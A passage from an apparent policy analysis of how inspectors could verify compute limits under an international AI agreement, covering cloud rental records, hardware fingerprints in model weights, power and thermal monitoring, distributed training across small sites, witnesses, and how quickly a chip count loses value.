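The inventory therefore has to include foreign cloud companies' customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they use, so another company often has a record of who rented them and when. An agreement could require cloud companies in every member state to keep these records and to find out who controls any shell company that rents from them, but a cloud company in a country outside the agreement might refuse to help.

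A finished model sometimes holds a clue to the hardware it was trained on. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes searching published weights for traces of the values they had before training, and trying to reproduce those values on different hardware configurations. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export the United States restricts. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation. The researchers confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for two of the six models.

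That is good evidence that someone used a Blackwell chip to create the initial weights. It suggests, but doesn't prove, that the companies also trained the models on Blackwells, and it can't show whether the chips were in China or in a rented data centre abroad. A developer who knows about the test could create the initial weights on a permitted chip and train on forbidden ones. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), an American official predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of the chips it had used.

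The test also needs a model to examine. Leading developers have models they have not released, so a list of public releases is a poor guide to past training runs. A state with a forbidden model would have even less reason to release it.

### Power and heat

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice the rated power of its chips once servers, cooling and other equipment are included. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore need around 140 megawatts. That takes a large grid connection or a private power station, and equipment to get rid of the heat.

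Satellite images can show this equipment, and companies keep archives of them. Inspectors could use these archives to establish when a building went up, when workers installed the cooling equipment and when the site expanded. Analysts used satellite images similarly to follow the steam over North Korea's reactor.

Working out which chips are inside is harder. Each of these collections of chips has a combined rated power of 70 megawatts, so any one of them would fit a site that needs 140 megawatts. The speed and power figures come from Epoch AI's database.

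| Chip | Number of chips | Computing capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 100,000 | about 77,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 175,000 | about 62,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 175,000 | about 55,000 |

The most capable site in the table has nearly twice the computing capacity of the least capable, although all four use the same amount of power. Inspectors could narrow this range if they had sales records for the chips, but they would still be uncertain about utilisation.

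Thermal images can show that a site was running when they were taken. The American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites have thermal sensors that resolve areas about 100 metres across. Together they pass over most places every eight days, usually in mid-morning. Without clouds, they would capture three or four images of a site during a 29-day training run. A state could probably escape notice by training only at night or by hiding its chips in a steelworks, which already gives off a lot of heat.

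Electricity records are more continuous. The size of a transformer limits how much power a site can take from the grid, and hourly meter readings could show when demand rose. If the state owns the power company, inspectors might check its records against the accounts of a foreign fuel supplier or the transformer manufacturer. Even a perfect record of a large site's electricity use would not show what the chips computed.

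Power is sometimes more useful for showing that chips were not where their owner said they were. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. If no building in Thailand had the power to run them, most of the servers must have sat idle or gone somewhere else.

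A smaller hidden site would be much harder to notice. Ten thousand H100s would need about 14 megawatts, which would not be unusual for an ordinary industrial plant. They would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a state that could use nearly all of a two-year gap could finish such a run with months to spare.

### Training over many small sites

A state could go further and spread the chips among hundreds or thousands of buildings. In 2025, MIRI proposed an agreement that would require owners to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together over a network, or had connections faster than 25 gigabits a second. Few buildings other than data centres have internet connections that fast, and MIRI expected slower connections to make training impractical.

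MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) identifies a weakness in this plan. Small groups of chips, or nodes, can each work through a different part of the training data and exchange the resulting weight changes over the internet. Joining nodes in this way was already forbidden, but if inspectors found one node below the limit, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

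A researcher reviewed published experiments on distributed training and built a simulator to predict how well it would work at larger scales. The proposed remedy is a second limit, on memory, which would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

Nvidia's H20 chip has only about 15 percent of an H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. An evader could put more than 100 H20s in one node without passing the original limit on computing speed, but the memory limit would allow only 13. In MIRI's simulations, adding the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, and the evader needed five times as many nodes.

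The extra nodes probably matter more than the cost, since a state that badly wants a forbidden model may pay double. Every node needs a building, a power supply, an internet connection and somebody to repair it. MIRI expects the network to have tens of thousands of nodes and thinks a state would be highly unlikely to keep it secret. It also proposes that governments locate a very large share of existing chips at the start of the agreement, reward people who report secret operations, and allow challenge inspections of random or suspicious sites. Inspectors at one node might find traces of its connections to the others, although the operators could disguise the traffic.

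The simulator extrapolates to scales that nobody has tried, so its exact figures are uncertain. MIRI also seems to assume a larger or faster run than one of 10²⁶ operations, which would have been enough for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Ten thousand H100s divided into nodes of 16 would occupy only 625 sites. Slower connections between sites would make training less efficient, so the true number of sites would be higher, but perhaps not in the tens of thousands.

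Such a network would be much harder to detect after it had shut down. A node of 16 H100s uses about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as a public electric-car charger, and would not show up in a satellite image. Challenge inspections work best while the chips are still connected. To find a past network, investigators would have to look for a buyer of hundreds of small servers, internet companies that still had traffic records, and the technicians who visited the sites.

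### People who would know

Each additional person who knows about a secret project makes it more likely that someone will talk. If each person has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is 22 percent with 50 people and 92 percent with 500. This assumes that people decide independently, but they may not if they all fear the same security service. Managers can also keep most workers ignorant. A technician may install a server without knowing that it belongs to a forbidden network, much as the engineers who designed Libya's reprocessing plant didn't know who their client was.

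Those engineers were still useful to the IAEA two decades later. Inspectors looking for past training should therefore talk to people who would not consider themselves witnesses, such as electricians who connected a building, drivers who delivered servers and contractors who repaired the cooling. A driver won't know what the chips computed but may remember where they were delivered. Former employees might say more than current ones, because they no longer depend on the employer and some may have left the country.

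MIRI's agreement would give researchers incentives and legal protection for reporting secret operations, and its summary of verification methods suggests arranging interviews with insiders in advance. The protection should also cover technicians and contractors, since far more of them than researchers would visit the sites. They would need a way to contact inspectors without going through their employer, and protection from prosecution or lawsuits over trade secrets. If inspectors regularly interviewed staff chosen at random, an informant would attract less attention.

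These measures would not be enough in a state that punishes informants' families. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people without government observers, and to take them and their families abroad. Hans Blix told the Council that by March 2003 inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. A refusal in those conditions is very weak evidence of whether the person had anything to reveal.

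Witnesses can also lie, especially if there is a reward. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used the story in its case for the 2003 invasion. Inspectors should treat an accusation mainly as a lead and ask for details they can check, such as a serial number, a delivery date or a building's location.

### How quickly an old count loses value

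Even an accurate chip count soon goes out of date. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. If the total stock grows at that rate, the chips in today's count will make up 40 percent of it after one year and 16 percent after two.

This is reassuring if the main concern is the balance between rivals. Suppose two states have 200,000 chips between them, and one hides 10,000 when the baseline is set but hides no more after that. The advantage from the hidden chips shrinks quickly as both states buy new chips that inspectors can track from the factory. Spending years searching for the last few thousand old chips might then be wasted effort.

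But the hidden chips also become more useful as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. In this example, the computing needed falls by two-thirds each year, an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Years after the baseline | Hidden chips as a share of the total | Days they need to match a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 percent | 290 |
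| 1 | 2 percent | 96 |
| 2 | 0.8 percent | 32 |
| 3 | 0.3 percent | 11 |

After three years the hidden chips are a negligible part of the total, but they can train what was once a frontier model in less than two weeks. If the state already trained such a model during the gap, it can use the chips to run or improve that model.

Which trend matters more depends on the agreement's purpose. A small, old stock of hidden chips soon becomes unimportant if the aim is to stop either state from getting far ahead, but it becomes a bigger problem every year if the aim is to prevent anyone from having a model above some level of danger. Halting chip production would make matters worse in one respect. With no new chips being added, the hidden ones would remain 5 percent of the total until chips began to wear out, while any continuing research made them more capable.
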